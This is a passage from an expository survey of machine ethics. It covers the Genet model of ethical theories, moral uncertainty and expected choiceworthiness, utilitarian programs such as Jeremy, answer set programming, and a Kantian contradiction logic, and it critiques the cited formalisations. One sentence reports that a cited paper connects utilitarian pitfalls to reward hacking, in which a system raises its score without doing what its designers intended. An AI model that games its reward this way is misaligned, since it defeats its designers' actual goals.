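Formula B really means that every horse with a head is an animal with a head. Since all horses are animals, both formulas are true, and so is the sentence. But the same methods can be applied to a false sentence, "every head of a horse is a horse":

```
A   ∀x (∃y (Horse(y) ∧ HeadOf(x,y)) → Horse(x))
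B   ∀x ((Horse(x) ∧ ∃y HeadOf(y,x)) → Horse(x))
```

Method A correctly gives a false formula. Method B's formula means that every horse with a head is a horse, which is true by logic alone, so the method worked for the original sentence only by chance.

Moral rules need the same check. If a translator decides that "kill" covers only direct killing, not letting someone die, then "deceive" should also exclude letting someone keep a false belief, unless the translator has a reason to treat the two differently.

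Reinmuth (2020) discusses a related test by Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda, under which a formula is adequate only if the valid arguments containing it correspond to arguments that people find correct in ordinary language. Standard deontic logic counts the inference from "you ought to post the letter" to "you ought to post it or burn it" as valid, so in this case it fails the test for anyone who rejects the inference.

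### Rautenbach and Keet's three-layer model

Rautenbach and Keet, computer scientists at the University of Cape Town, wanted a machine to be able to use whichever moral theory its user holds. Their model has three layers. The top layer, called Genet ("general ethical theory"), specifies the fields used to describe any theory. The middle layer contains base theories, such as utilitarianism, which fill in some of those fields. The bottom layer contains instances, which each complete a base theory for one person, family or business.

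| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| baseTheory, instanceName | Names, such as "egoism" and "Mia's egoism" |
| agent | The person, family or business the machine reasons for, but never the machine itself |
| patientKinds | Who counts morally: humans, other animals, nature, other sentient beings, or any combination of these |
| influenceThresholds | How far someone can be under the influence of substances, or of events such as a bereavement, before their requests lose weight |
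| consequentiality | True if the theory judges consequences, false if it judges actions themselves |
| principles | At least one kind of action or outcome, marked as good or bad and as applying to the agent, to others or to everyone |

A base theory also specifies whether users may add or remove principles.

Rautenbach and Keet store each theory as XML, a text format that puts data inside named tags. A separate schema lists the permitted tags and values, so software can reject a file in which a required field is missing. They also converted the model into OWL, a language for automated reasoning about categories. An egoist instance for Mia would look roughly like this:

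```
<ethicalTheory instanceName="Mia's egoism"
               baseTheory="egoism" consequentiality="true">
  <agent name="Mia"/>
  <patientKinds><patientKind>human</patientKind></patientKinds>
  <influenceThresholds substance="30" external="0"/>
  <principles>
    <principle specification="physiologySatisfaction"
               subject="agent" morality="true"/>
    <principle specification="esteemSatisfaction"
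               subject="agent" morality="true"/>
  </principles>
</ethicalTheory>
```

The full version has five principles, one for each need in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physiology, safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation. The four base theories compare as follows:

| Theory | Judges | Who counts | Principles | Verdict on Mia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Consequences | Humans | Maslow's five needs, for everyone | Refuse |
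| Egoism | Consequences | Humans | The same needs, for the agent only | Refuse |
| Christian divine command theory | Actions | Humans, animals, nature | Six principles from the Ten Commandments | Either |
| Kantianism | Actions | Humans | Universal willability is good, treating people as mere means is bad | Serve |

A utilitarian user may remove a principle, such as the one about love. A Christian may add principles but not remove any, and a Kantian may do neither.

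Genet only stores theories, so Rautenbach and Keet sketched the reasoning that a machine might do with them. For egoism it goes like this:

1. Obeying Mia satisfies her need for esteem, so serving the drink has some good in it.
2. Mia is 85% drunk and her threshold is 30%, so her request carries no weight. Serving the drink is therefore good but optional.
3. The drink harms her body, so serving it also has some bad in it.
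4. Because the good is optional, the bad wins, and the robot should refuse.

Utilitarianism gives the same result because Mia is the only person affected. In the Kantian argument, an action has to pass two tests. Rautenbach and Keet hold that refusing Mia the drink passes the first, universal willability, but fails the second because the robot treats her as a mere means to its own goal of healing her. Refusing is therefore wrong, and Mia gets her drink. Under the commandments both options are permissible, so the manufacturer's settings determine what the robot does.

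In their Kantian argument, Rautenbach and Keet test the wrong action. They imagine a world in which robots always obey their masters, which tests serving the drink rather than refusing it. They also treat refusing Mia as a denial of her rational autonomy, even though her Kantian file sets a 50% threshold for substances. If she is 85% drunk, her request should carry no weight here either.

These mistakes are possible because much of the work happens outside the file. Genet records the version of the theory, its list of principles and who counts morally, but it does not define the primitives. "mereMeans" is only text, and the schema would accept any other text in its place. The model also has no weights. If Mia had set her threshold at 90%, her request would have counted, and the reasoner would have had to weigh her esteem against her health without guidance from the file.

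The reasoner also has to decide how far ahead to look. Rautenbach and Keet describe a utilitarian robot bartender with a very drunk customer. Another drink would make her happier that evening, which favours serving it, but would also give her a worse hangover, which favours refusing. If the hangover might lead her to stop drinking, serving the drink could do more good in the long run. They argue that the time frame belongs to the reasoner, not the theory. This is doubtful, since a utilitarian who counts only this evening and one who counts a whole lifetime disagree about what matters.

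The model's code also differs from its description in smaller ways. The printed schema has no field for whether users may change the principles, so it would accept a Kantian file with an extra principle. The ban on killing includes killing oneself in the text but covers only killing others in the XML example, so a program using that file would have no principle against suicide.

By Carnap's criteria, Genet makes the structure of a theory more exact but leaves its main concepts as vague as before. The different verdicts on Mia are also weak evidence that the files capture the theories, because someone who knew only the theories' names could have written much the same arguments, apart from the drunkenness threshold. The format is more useful as a record of the translator's decisions, because the translator has to write down who counts and whom the machine serves.

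### One theory or several

With Genet, a machine can switch theories by loading another file. Rautenbach and Keet advise against doing this often, because people could then pick whichever theory suits them at the moment, and they do not allow any changes to a theory while the machine is running. *MET* (2026) instead gives a language model a list of moral frameworks and has the model select the relevant ones for each situation. The list includes different ways of handling uncertainty between theories.

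A machine can also use several theories at once. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), the designer ranks the theories, and a higher-ranked theory always takes priority over a lower one. In the paper's main example, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin and an absolutist theory favours waiting, so the planner follows whichever theory the designer ranked higher. If the designer ranks them equally, the planner needs another way to choose between the two actions.

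The best-known method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is a score for how much reason a theory gives to choose an option, and credence is the degree of confidence someone has in a theory, from 0 to 1. The credences add up to 1. The score of each option is:

```
EC(a) = Σ credence(t) × choiceworthiness of a according to t
```

The sum covers every theory t. Here is an example with invented numbers for Mia:

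| Theory | Credence | Serve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect people's choices | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Promote well-being | 0.4 | −20 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −2 | 0 |

Serving the drink scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so the robot refuses. It follows the theory in which it has less credence because more is at stake under that theory. A robot that followed the theory in which it had the most credence, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory, would serve the drink. MacAskill and Ord argue against this rule in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018).

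The result depends on the two theories using the same unit. If the well-being theory used a unit twice as large, serving the drink would score −10 instead of −20. Refusing would still score higher on that theory, but the total for serving would be 6 − 4 = 2, and the robot would bring the drink. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which uses this sum as the reward for a learning agent, makes the same point with one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". It also expresses doubt that utilitarianism and deontology have a common scale. Some theories don't supply numbers. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* gives the example of a Kantian theory in which lying is worse than not lying, but not by any particular amount.

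One response is to give every theory the same range, for example by scoring its best option 1 and its worst option 0. Serving Mia then scores 0.6 and refusing scores 0.4. With only two options, this method always favours the side with more credence, so it discards the information about stakes that made expected choiceworthiness attractive. Another response is to treat theories as voters. Scallan reports that Marcus Pivato presented this idea at the FEAR tutorial in November 2026, using methods such as the Borda count, which gives an option a point for every option ranked below it. Voting works even for theories that only rank options. But Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that My Favourite Theory, the Borda count and some ways of equalising scales can all recommend a series of choices that every theory involved considers worse than the opposite series.

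Even with a common scale, a theory with extreme scores can dominate the total. If someone has a credence of 0.01 in a theory that scores serving alcohol at −10,000, that theory contributes −100 and outweighs both of the others. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises expected choiceworthiness for this reason and proposes alternatives.

The credences also need a source. Szabo and Modgil consider basing each theory's credence on the share of people who support it. Baum and Slavkovik object that somebody must still make moral decisions about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

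Szabo and Modgil also argue that credences should depend on the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin if the blockade continues, but the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether it will. They would therefore give utilitarianism less weight when evaluating the choice to save the insulin, but leave its weight unchanged for saving the patient, because the robot can predict the outcome of that choice well.

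If a theory's weight can differ between options, the robot may choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose options A and B score 10 and 9 under one theory, and 2 and 1 under another. If the theories have weights of 0.1 and 0.9 for A but 0.5 each for B, then A totals 2.8 and B totals 5, so the robot chooses B. Szabo and Modgil accept this result, comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. A designer who finds it unacceptable can use the same weights for every option, and A will then win. But in the hospital, the robot would then have to trust utilitarianism less about the patient as well, even though the theory's prediction there is reliable.

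## Utilitarianism as a calculation over outcomes

In the example about moral uncertainty, the well-being theory gave Mia's drink a score of −20, a number made up for the purpose. A utilitarian program has to work out such scores itself. To turn "bring about the most good" into a calculation, a programmer breaks it into steps:

1. List the options.
2. For each option, list the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
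3. For each outcome, give every person affected a number for how well off they are.
4. Add up the numbers in each outcome, multiply each sum by the outcome's probability, and add up the results.
5. Choose the option with the highest total.

The fourth step as a formula is:

```
EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × Σᵢ w(i, o)
```

EU(a) is the expected utility of option a, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent chooses a, and w(i, o) is the welfare of person i in that outcome.

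*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* gives numbers for its case about stealing insulin. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his next delivery is two hours away. In each hour that he waits, he dies with a probability of 0.6. His neighbour Carla has some insulin. If he takes it, both survive with a probability of 0.6, only Hal dies with 0.15, only Carla dies with 0.15, and both die with 0.1. A death counts as −10 and nothing else counts:

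```
Steal now:        0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5
Wait both hours:  (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) × (−10) = −8.4
```

Hal should therefore steal the insulin. The theft enters the calculation only through its effects. If the designer also wants Carla's distress to count, they must give it a number too, and the verdict stays the same for any penalty smaller than 3.4.

### Changing one choice at a time

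We can fill in the formula in several ways. Suppose a program advises a care home with ten residents on how to spend a grant. Each person's welfare is scored from 0 to 10 for each year, and all the numbers are invented.

| Option | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 residents at 6 | 10 residents at 9, once the plants have grown |
| Five extra beds | 15 residents at 5 | 15 residents at 3, because of overcrowding |
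| New therapy | An even chance of 10 residents at 8 or 10 at 2 | The same |

The first version of the program adds up the residents' expected welfare over one year. Each of the other versions differs from it in one way.

| Version | Garden | Beds | Therapy | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, expected, one year, residents only | 60 | 75 | 50 | Beds |
| Average instead of total | 6 | 5 | 5 | Garden |
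| Actual outcome, if the therapy would work | 60 | 75 | 80 | Therapy |
| Two years instead of one | 150 | 120 | 100 | Garden |
| People on the waiting list also count | 80 | 75 | 70 | Garden |

The last version includes five applicants, each with a welfare of 4 if they stay at home. Every option then involves the same fifteen people, so totals and averages rank the options in the same order. The two rankings can differ only when the number of people counted varies between options.

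Philosophers argue about totals and averages mainly for decisions that affect how many people will exist, and both methods have awkward results there. The total method ranks 61 people at a welfare of 1 above ten people at 6. If there are already ten people at 6, the average method ranks adding one person at −5 above adding ten at 2, because the first gives an average of 5 and the second gives 4. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) cites proofs that no ranking of populations by welfare can meet a set of reasonable conditions without some consequence of this sort.

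A program cannot base its decision on the actual outcome, because nobody knows yet whether the therapy will work. The actual outcome can only be used to judge the decision afterwards. By that standard, a program that recommended the beds may have been wrong even though it made no mistake with the information it had. Programs therefore calculate expected outcomes, and many utilitarians also define the right act by its expected outcome.

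### Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, an early program that gives people moral advice. The program implements Jeremy Bentham's hedonistic act utilitarianism, in which the good is pleasure minus displeasure.

The user describes each possible action and names the people it affects. For each person, the user then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converts the pleasure level into a number from 2 to −2 and the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, they are equally right.

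For example, a woman may be wondering whether to visit her father or phone him:

```
Visit:  father 2 × 0.8,  daughter −1 × 0.5  →  1.1
Phone:  father 1 × 0.8,  daughter  0 × 0.8  →  0.8
```

Jeremy recommends the visit. But her estimates are rough, and if she rates her father's chance of enjoying it one step lower, as "somewhat likely", the visit scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and Jeremy recommends the phone call instead.

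Jeremy also takes much simpler input than Bentham's own method. Lander University lists that method's factors as intensity, duration, certainty, how soon the pleasure comes, whether it leads to more pleasure, and whether pain follows it. Jeremy's users enter only intensity and certainty, so a pleasant minute and a pleasant year get the same score unless the user allows for the difference.

Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine can follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same data, because it does the arithmetic strictly instead of guessing, can be impartial, and can consider every action. But they concede that most ethicists think the theory conflicts with intuition because it can violate individual rights. In their example, it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

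Jeremy's short scale makes this problem worse. Agony for one person counts as −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 at worst, and mild amusement for three people can count as 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4. If the only alternative is to do nothing, Jeremy recommends tormenting one person to amuse three. Anderson and colleagues moved on to a theory with several duties but kept scoring each action from 2 to −2.

### Act and rule utilitarianism as logic programs

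In Jeremy, the user works out the consequences and the program only adds them up. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) uses two existing tools to have the program derive the consequences as well.

The first is answer set programming, which *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) describes as a well-known way to specify common-sense knowledge and optimisation problems. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver looks for sets of statements that fit them:

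```
asleep.
mayWake  :- urgentDose.
letSleep :- asleep, not mayWake.
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and "not" means that the program cannot derive the statement that follows. An answer set satisfies every rule and contains only what the rules support. Here the only answer set consists of "asleep" and "letSleep". If the programmer adds the fact "urgentDose", the program derives "mayWake" instead of "letSleep", so answer set programs can handle rules with exceptions.

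The second tool is the event calculus, a formalism for reasoning about change. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) gives its three basic concepts: events, which are actions that may occur; fluents, which are properties that vary over time; and timepoints, which are instants. A fluent normally stays true until an event ends it, so a patient who falls asleep at ten is still asleep at three unless something has woken her.

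Berreby and colleagues use four models. The action model calculates what happens, and the causal model traces which events led to which. A model of the Good assigns values to events, and a model of the Right determines which actions are permissible. In their example, a doctor chooses between three treatments for a disease that is hard to live with, each for a group of 100 patients. Giving a treatment is an event that starts fluents recording how many patients it will help or harm, and these trigger further events, the cures and deaths. The program follows this chain to infer that the treatment caused the deaths. In some earlier systems, the programmer had to state directly that a certain action amounts to intentional killing.

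To score an event, the program multiplies the number of people involved by a weight for their group and a weight for the value or right at stake. An action's score is the sum over everything it causes. In simplified notation, act utilitarianism then takes two rules:

```
forbidden(X) :- score(X,S), score(Y,T), T > S.
permitted(X) :- action(X), not forbidden(X).
```

An action is permissible if no other action has a higher score, and impermissible otherwise. The result depends on the model of the Good.

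| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured / dead / unchanged | 15 / 20 / 65 | 30 / 25 / 45 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Score if the Good is the value of helpfulness | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Score if the Good is respect for the right to life | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Act utilitarianism uses the same rule whether outcomes are judged by helpfulness or by the right to life, but it permits different treatments. When outcomes are judged by helpfulness, a cure counts for the treatment, a death counts against it, and an unchanged patient counts as zero, so the rule permits only Gamma. When they are judged by the right to life, any event that involves people without violating the right is good, so a patient who stays ill counts as much as one who recovers. The best treatment is then the one with the fewest deaths, and the rule permits only Alpha.

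Berreby and colleagues write that, under rule utilitarianism, an action must fall under a rule that leads to the best overall consequences if everyone, or nearly everyone, follows it. Their code applies a weaker test: it adds up the scores of the listed actions that fall under a rule and forbids them only if the total is negative. It does not compare rules with one another or account for how often people would perform each action.

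All three treatments fall under one rule, "give uncertain cures". With helpfulness as the Good, their total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, so the program permits all of them, including Alpha, which kills more patients than it cures. If the programmer had put Alpha under a separate rule, such as "give very risky treatments", that rule's total would be −5 and the program would forbid Alpha.

The printed code also contains a counting error. For each action, it records the name of the rule and the action's score, but not the name of the action, and an answer set cannot contain the same fact twice. The program therefore counts two actions that each score −5 under the same rule as one. If a third action scores 8, the correct total is −2, but the program calculates 3 and permits all three actions.

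### Formal properties of consequentialist principles

One way to find such mismatches is to state in advance which properties a principle should have and then prove whether its formalisation has them. Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, did this for five principles. They used the situation calculus, which represents a situation by the sequence of actions that led to it. As in Dietrich and List's format, each principle is a function from the available plans to the permissible ones:

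- Utilitarianism returns the plans with the best end state.
- Hedonism returns every plan that makes things better than they were at the start. (The name has nothing to do with pleasure here.)
- No New Harm excludes plans that lead to a new harm, unless every available plan leads to it.
- Remove Harm excludes plans that leave an existing harm in place, unless every available plan does.
- Harm Avoidance excludes plans that end with any harm, new or old, unless every available plan ends with it.

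In one example, a building full of employees is on fire, and a robot can evacuate them, put out the fire or call the fire department, in any order. If goodness is the number of uninjured employees, utilitarianism permits every plan that starts with evacuation. Hedonism permits no plan, because nobody is injured at the start and no plan can improve on that. If injuries and fire damage are both harms, No New Harm requires the robot to evacuate first, and Remove Harm requires it to put out the fire first. Harm Avoidance combines these two requirements, so it permits no plan.

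Limarga and colleagues tested the principles for fifteen properties. The first eight come from ethics and the rest from social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions.

| Property | Meaning | Principles that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Plans with the same end state get the same verdict | All |
| Maximal welfare | No available plan is better than a permitted one | Utilitarianism |
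| Aggregationism | A plan at least as good as a permitted one is permitted | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
| Independence | A permitted plan stays permitted whatever the alternatives are | Hedonism |
| Beneficence | Permitted plans improve on the start | Hedonism |
| Positive responsibility | Only what a plan newly brings about matters | No New Harm |
| Negative responsibility | Only what a plan leaves in place matters | Remove Harm |
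| Harmlessness | A plan is permitted if all its harms also occur in a permitted plan | The three harm principles |
| Consistency preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permitted | Utilitarianism |
| Iteration | Applying the principle again to the permitted plans changes nothing | All |
| Cut | Removing forbidden plans never makes a permitted plan forbidden | All |
| Aizerman | Removing forbidden plans never makes another plan permitted | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
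| Chernoff | Removing any plans never makes a remaining permitted plan forbidden | All |
| Sen | If two sets of plans share a permitted plan, whatever is permitted in their overlap is permitted in both | All |
| Arrow | If some permitted plans remain when the set shrinks, exactly those are permitted | All |

Utilitarianism always permits something because one plan must have the highest score, even if all of them are terrible. It fails independence because the best plan in a short list may not be the best in a different list. The harm principles fail the Aizerman property because they allow unavoidable harm. In the fire, Harm Avoidance at first forbids both evacuating first and putting out the fire first. If the extinguisher is broken, the robot can still evacuate people or call the fire department, but every remaining plan ends with fire damage. Evacuating first becomes permissible because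 that harm is now unavoidable. This change seems sensible, so failing a property is not always a fault.

The ten properties listed for utilitarianism do not test the goodness function, so a program that counted injuries as good would satisfy all of them. A robot that counted only its owner's welfare would also satisfy them, because the formal definition of aggregationism does not require adding up the welfare of different people, although Limarga and colleagues introduce it that way. They also leave uncertainty to future work, so each plan has exactly one outcome.

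### The cost of calculating consequences

All these programs choose from a handful of options. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem. It starts by assuming an oracle that returns the value of any action's outcome in one step. Finding the best of n single actions then takes about n steps, which is easy.

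The calculation becomes difficult when an agent can combine actions. The value of a combination may differ from the sum of the values of its actions, so the program has to evaluate each combination separately. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters. Twenty actions give about a million, or 6.6 billion billion if the order matters. A computer that checks a million combinations per second would need about one second for the unordered twenty-action combinations and about 210,000 years for the ordered ones.

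Real programs have no oracle and must predict the consequences. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a probability that depends on its causes. Calculating probabilities in an arbitrary network, whether exactly or approximately, is NP-hard, so almost all computer scientists believe no efficient method exists for every case. The calculation is easy for some restricted networks, such as a simple chain of causes, but the real situation may not have that structure. If an agent can observe only part of its surroundings and must plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every such problem.

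These results concern the worst case, so a care home can still compare three ways to spend a grant. But a program with a larger problem has to limit its search, for instance to plans of three actions or to the next hour. It then returns the best plan it has examined, which may be wrong by the utilitarian standard because a better plan may need a fourth action.

Some approximate methods guarantee a result within a certain distance of the best one. Stenseke points out that somebody has to justify that distance. If the best plan is worth 100 and the program's plan is worth 50, the difference could be fifty lives. A utilitarian might answer that the program should search until further searching would do more harm than good, but to work that out, the program would need to estimate how good the unexamined plans are.

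Utilitarians have a better answer. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick presented their principle as a standard for what makes acts right, not as a strict decision procedure. An agent may meet that standard more often by following simple rules than by calculating. This saves the theory, but a program's verdict of "permitted" then becomes an estimate that the act meets the standard. Somebody also still has to calculate which rules have good results, although they can do so in advance. Stenseke suggests that exhaustive calculation suits tasks with plenty of time, such as planning a fair distribution of goods, but not emergencies.

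### Where the numbers come from

Critics object that whoever encodes the theory invents the welfare numbers. Even unlimited computing power would not supply them. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* gives the example of scoring an injury at −10 and a death at −100, which implies that ten injuries are as bad as one death. Few people would accept that, and there is no agreed method for finding better numbers. Limarga and colleagues also admit that it is hard to weigh injured people against a damaged building.

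As with Mia's happiness, the verdict depends on what the numbers measure. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* mentions a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. A robot that maximises pleasure might try to end the fast, while one that satisfies preferences would leave the monk alone.

Comparing utilities between people is harder still. A person's choices can show that she prefers tea to coffee, and her choices between gambles can show how strongly, relative to her other preferences. But they don't give a unit for comparing her preferences with anyone else's. Suppose Ann would gain 3 from the only spare blanket and Ben would gain 2, so maximising the total gives it to Ann. Doubling all of Ben's numbers describes his preferences equally well, but his gain becomes 4 and the blanket goes to him instead.

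Utilitarians can reply that such comparisons are unavoidable. A nurse with one free hour and two patients has to decide who needs her more, and if she tosses a coin, she treats their needs as equal. A program at least makes the comparison visible, so others can challenge it.

They can also reply that a program often does not need exact numbers. In the treatment example, a cure and a death have equal weight. Suppose instead that a death is d times as bad as a cure is good, and that the doctor may also treat nobody, which scores 0. Gamma scores 50 − 30d, so it is the best option if d is below about 1.7. Above that, it is best to treat nobody. The doctor only has to judge whether d is above or below 1.7.

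This second reply works well when one or two numbers are in doubt, but less well when everyone's scale is. The usual solution is to give everyone the same scale and count everyone equally, which is a moral decision and not a measurement. The framework by Berreby and colleagues lets the encoder give children more weight than adults instead. A program that used such weights would no longer follow Bentham, who counted everyone's pleasure equally.

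Errors in the numbers also matter more when a machine searches hard for the highest score. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that many classic problems of utilitarianism reappear in AI research, especially as reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. It suggests that researchers look at philosophers' responses to these problems, particularly constraints that rule out certain actions.

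## Kant's universal law as a test for contradiction

Immanuel Kant's ethics rules out actions without assigning numbers to welfare. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he based morality on one principle, the categorical imperative, and stated it in several ways. The first, the formula of universal law, is to act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, which specifies an action and its purpose.

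In Olson's main example, Karli wants to travel but has no money, so she considers falsely promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan. To apply the formula, she imagines a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes false promises to get it. Her plan is wrong if she cannot will it together with that world without contradiction. Whether she would like that world is irrelevant, which is why Olson distinguishes the test from the golden rule.

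Computers seem well suited to testing for consistency. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggested that a machine could use such a test to sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. But philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

| Reading | What goes wrong in the imagined world | What a program needs to know |
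|---|---|---|
| Logical | The action becomes impossible | Which practices the action depends on |
| Teleological | The law conflicts with a natural purpose | A list of natural purposes |
| Practical | The action no longer achieves its purpose | The agent's purpose, and what causes what |

On the logical reading, Karli's plan fails because the practice of promising would not exist in a world where everyone made false promises. This reading has trouble with actions that don't depend on a social practice. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Killing remains possible however many people do it, so a program that checks whether universalising an action makes it impossible would find nothing wrong.

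The teleological reading assumes that people or their instincts have built-in purposes. According to the encyclopedia article *Categorical Imperative*, H. J. Paton found this idea in Kant's "law of nature" version of the formula, and it fits Kant's argument against suicide. The article adds that Kant explicitly used "law of nature" to mean only a law that is uniformly followed. A programmer who chose the teleological reading would have to specify what human life is for before testing any maxim.

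The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends the practical reading, and both Olson and Singh use it. The mother wants to sleep, which requires her to be alive. If all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother might have killed her, so she could not count on being alive to sleep. The practical reading can therefore forbid killing, but a program based on it needs the action's purpose as input, while one based on the logical reading could test the action alone.

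### Olson's logic

Olson writes a maxim with the operator For, which joins an action or omission to a purpose:

```
For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))
```

Two more operators, Wills and Causes, express what an agent wills and what an action brings about. Six rules connect them. In the table, x is an action or omission by agent a, and p and q are states of affairs.

| Rule | From | Infer | In words |
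|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Causes(x, p) | x → p | If the action causes a result and the agent does it, the result occurs |
| R2 | Wills(a, p) | ¬Wills(a, ¬p) | Nobody wills a thing and its opposite |
| R3 | p → q | Wills(a, p) → Wills(a, q) | Whoever wills something wills all that follows from it |
| R4 | Wills(a, p) | Alive(a) | Willing anything requires being alive |
| R5 | For(x, p) | x ∧ Wills(a, p) | To act for a purpose is to do the action and will the purpose |
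| R6 | For(x, p) | Causes(x, p) | The action is a means to the purpose |

R4 is one instance of a more general rule that willing has necessary conditions. Olson mentions freedom as another condition but does not give a complete list.

Some of the rules imply more than they seem to. Under R3, a patient who wills a filling and knows that it will hurt also wills the pain. R1, R5 and R6 together imply that every purposeful action succeeds. For example, John tried to deceive Sally about the way to work but accidentally told her the truth. Under these rules, he could not have acted for the purpose of deceiving her, because that would imply that she was deceived. Olson justifies R6 by saying that a rational agent must believe that the action is a means to the end, but R6 requires it to actually be one. This matters less when the logic is used to test a plan than when it is used to describe what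 somebody did.

To universalise a maxim, Olson replaces names with variables. The agent's name and any names in the purpose become "every", and the other names in the action become "some". Karli's maxim turns into this law:

```
U    ∀x (Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))
```

So everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Keeping Jan's name would have produced a world where everyone borrows from Jan.

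In the test, Karli wills the universal law and then her maxim, and the program checks whether the two, together with its background facts, lead to a contradiction. The maxim is permissible if and only if there is no contradiction.

Forbidding a maxim is easier than permitting one, because a single proof of a contradiction is enough to forbid it, while permitting it requires the program to establish that no such proof exists. No procedure can always do that for a logic with ordinary quantifiers and functions, such as Olson's. Olson also treats a maxim as impermissible by default if it cannot be proved permissible, so a program that ran out of time would forbid harmless actions.

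### The false promise

The program needs three background facts, given here in slightly simplified notation:

```
B1   ∃x (x ≠ karli ∧ Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)))
B2   ∀x ∀y (Causes(Does(x, promise(y)), HasTravelMoney(x)) → BelievesPromise(y))
B3   ∀y (BelievesPromise(y) → ¬∃u ∃v Does(u, falsePromise(v)))
```

B1 means that somebody else also wants travel money. B2 means that a promise to repay gets someone the money only if the other person believes it. B3 means that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

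Let M be Karli's maxim, and let K be the claim that her false promise to Jan causes her to have travel money. The derivation takes seven lines:

```
1   Wills(karli, U)                                   assumption
2   Wills(karli, M)                                   assumption
3   Wills(karli, ∃x ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))      from 1, by B1 and R3
4   Wills(karli, ∀y ¬BelievesPromise(y))              from 3, by B3 and R3
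5   Wills(karli, ¬K)                                  from 4, by B2 and R3
6   ¬Wills(karli, K)                                  from 5, by R2
7   Wills(karli, K)                                   from 2, by R6 and R3
```

Karli wills a world where someone makes a false promise, so she wills a world where nobody believes promises. A false promise is a promise, so she also wills that her false promise does not get her the money. But by willing her maxim, she wills that it does. These two results (lines 6 and 7) contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

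### How much the background facts contribute

Without B1, B2 and B3 there is no contradiction, so Karli is permitted to deceive Jan. Powers anticipated this problem, that a bare consistency test might be vacuous and forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, and considered adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. Olson's background facts serve a similar purpose.

B3 is too strong. Under it, a single false promise anywhere destroys all belief in promises, so Karli's own is enough. By R5, willing her maxim includes willing that she makes a false promise. Line 4 then follows from line 2, so the contradiction arises without the universal law. The derivation shows that her plan defeats itself under B3, whatever anyone else does.

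B3 also makes the program forbid honest promises. Suppose the program's description of the world includes one false promise that a stranger made years ago. By B3, nobody believes any promise to repay, and by B2, nobody gets travel money by making one. If Karli now wants to borrow from Jan and intends to repay, her maxim leads to the same contradiction, so the program forbids it.

Olson concedes that promising survives occasional breaches and that the quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express this. The planned solution is to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". A milder fact is already available in the existing notation:

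```
B3*  U → ∀y ¬BelievesPromise(y)
```

If everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. With B3* in place of B3, a single false promise doesn't destroy belief in promises, and the contradiction depends on universalising the maxim, as Kant intended. But B3* covers only this maxim. A false promise to get rent money would need another fact, and whoever writes these facts has to work out what would happen if everyone acted on each maxim, which is most of the work in applying Kant's test.

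Olson argues that, given enough non-moral knowledge, the logic can be used to derive moral conclusions without built-in moral intuitions. B3* is at least non-moral, because people can dispute it by studying how trust breaks down, without first agreeing that lying is wrong.

### Murder, refusing help and two kinds of duty

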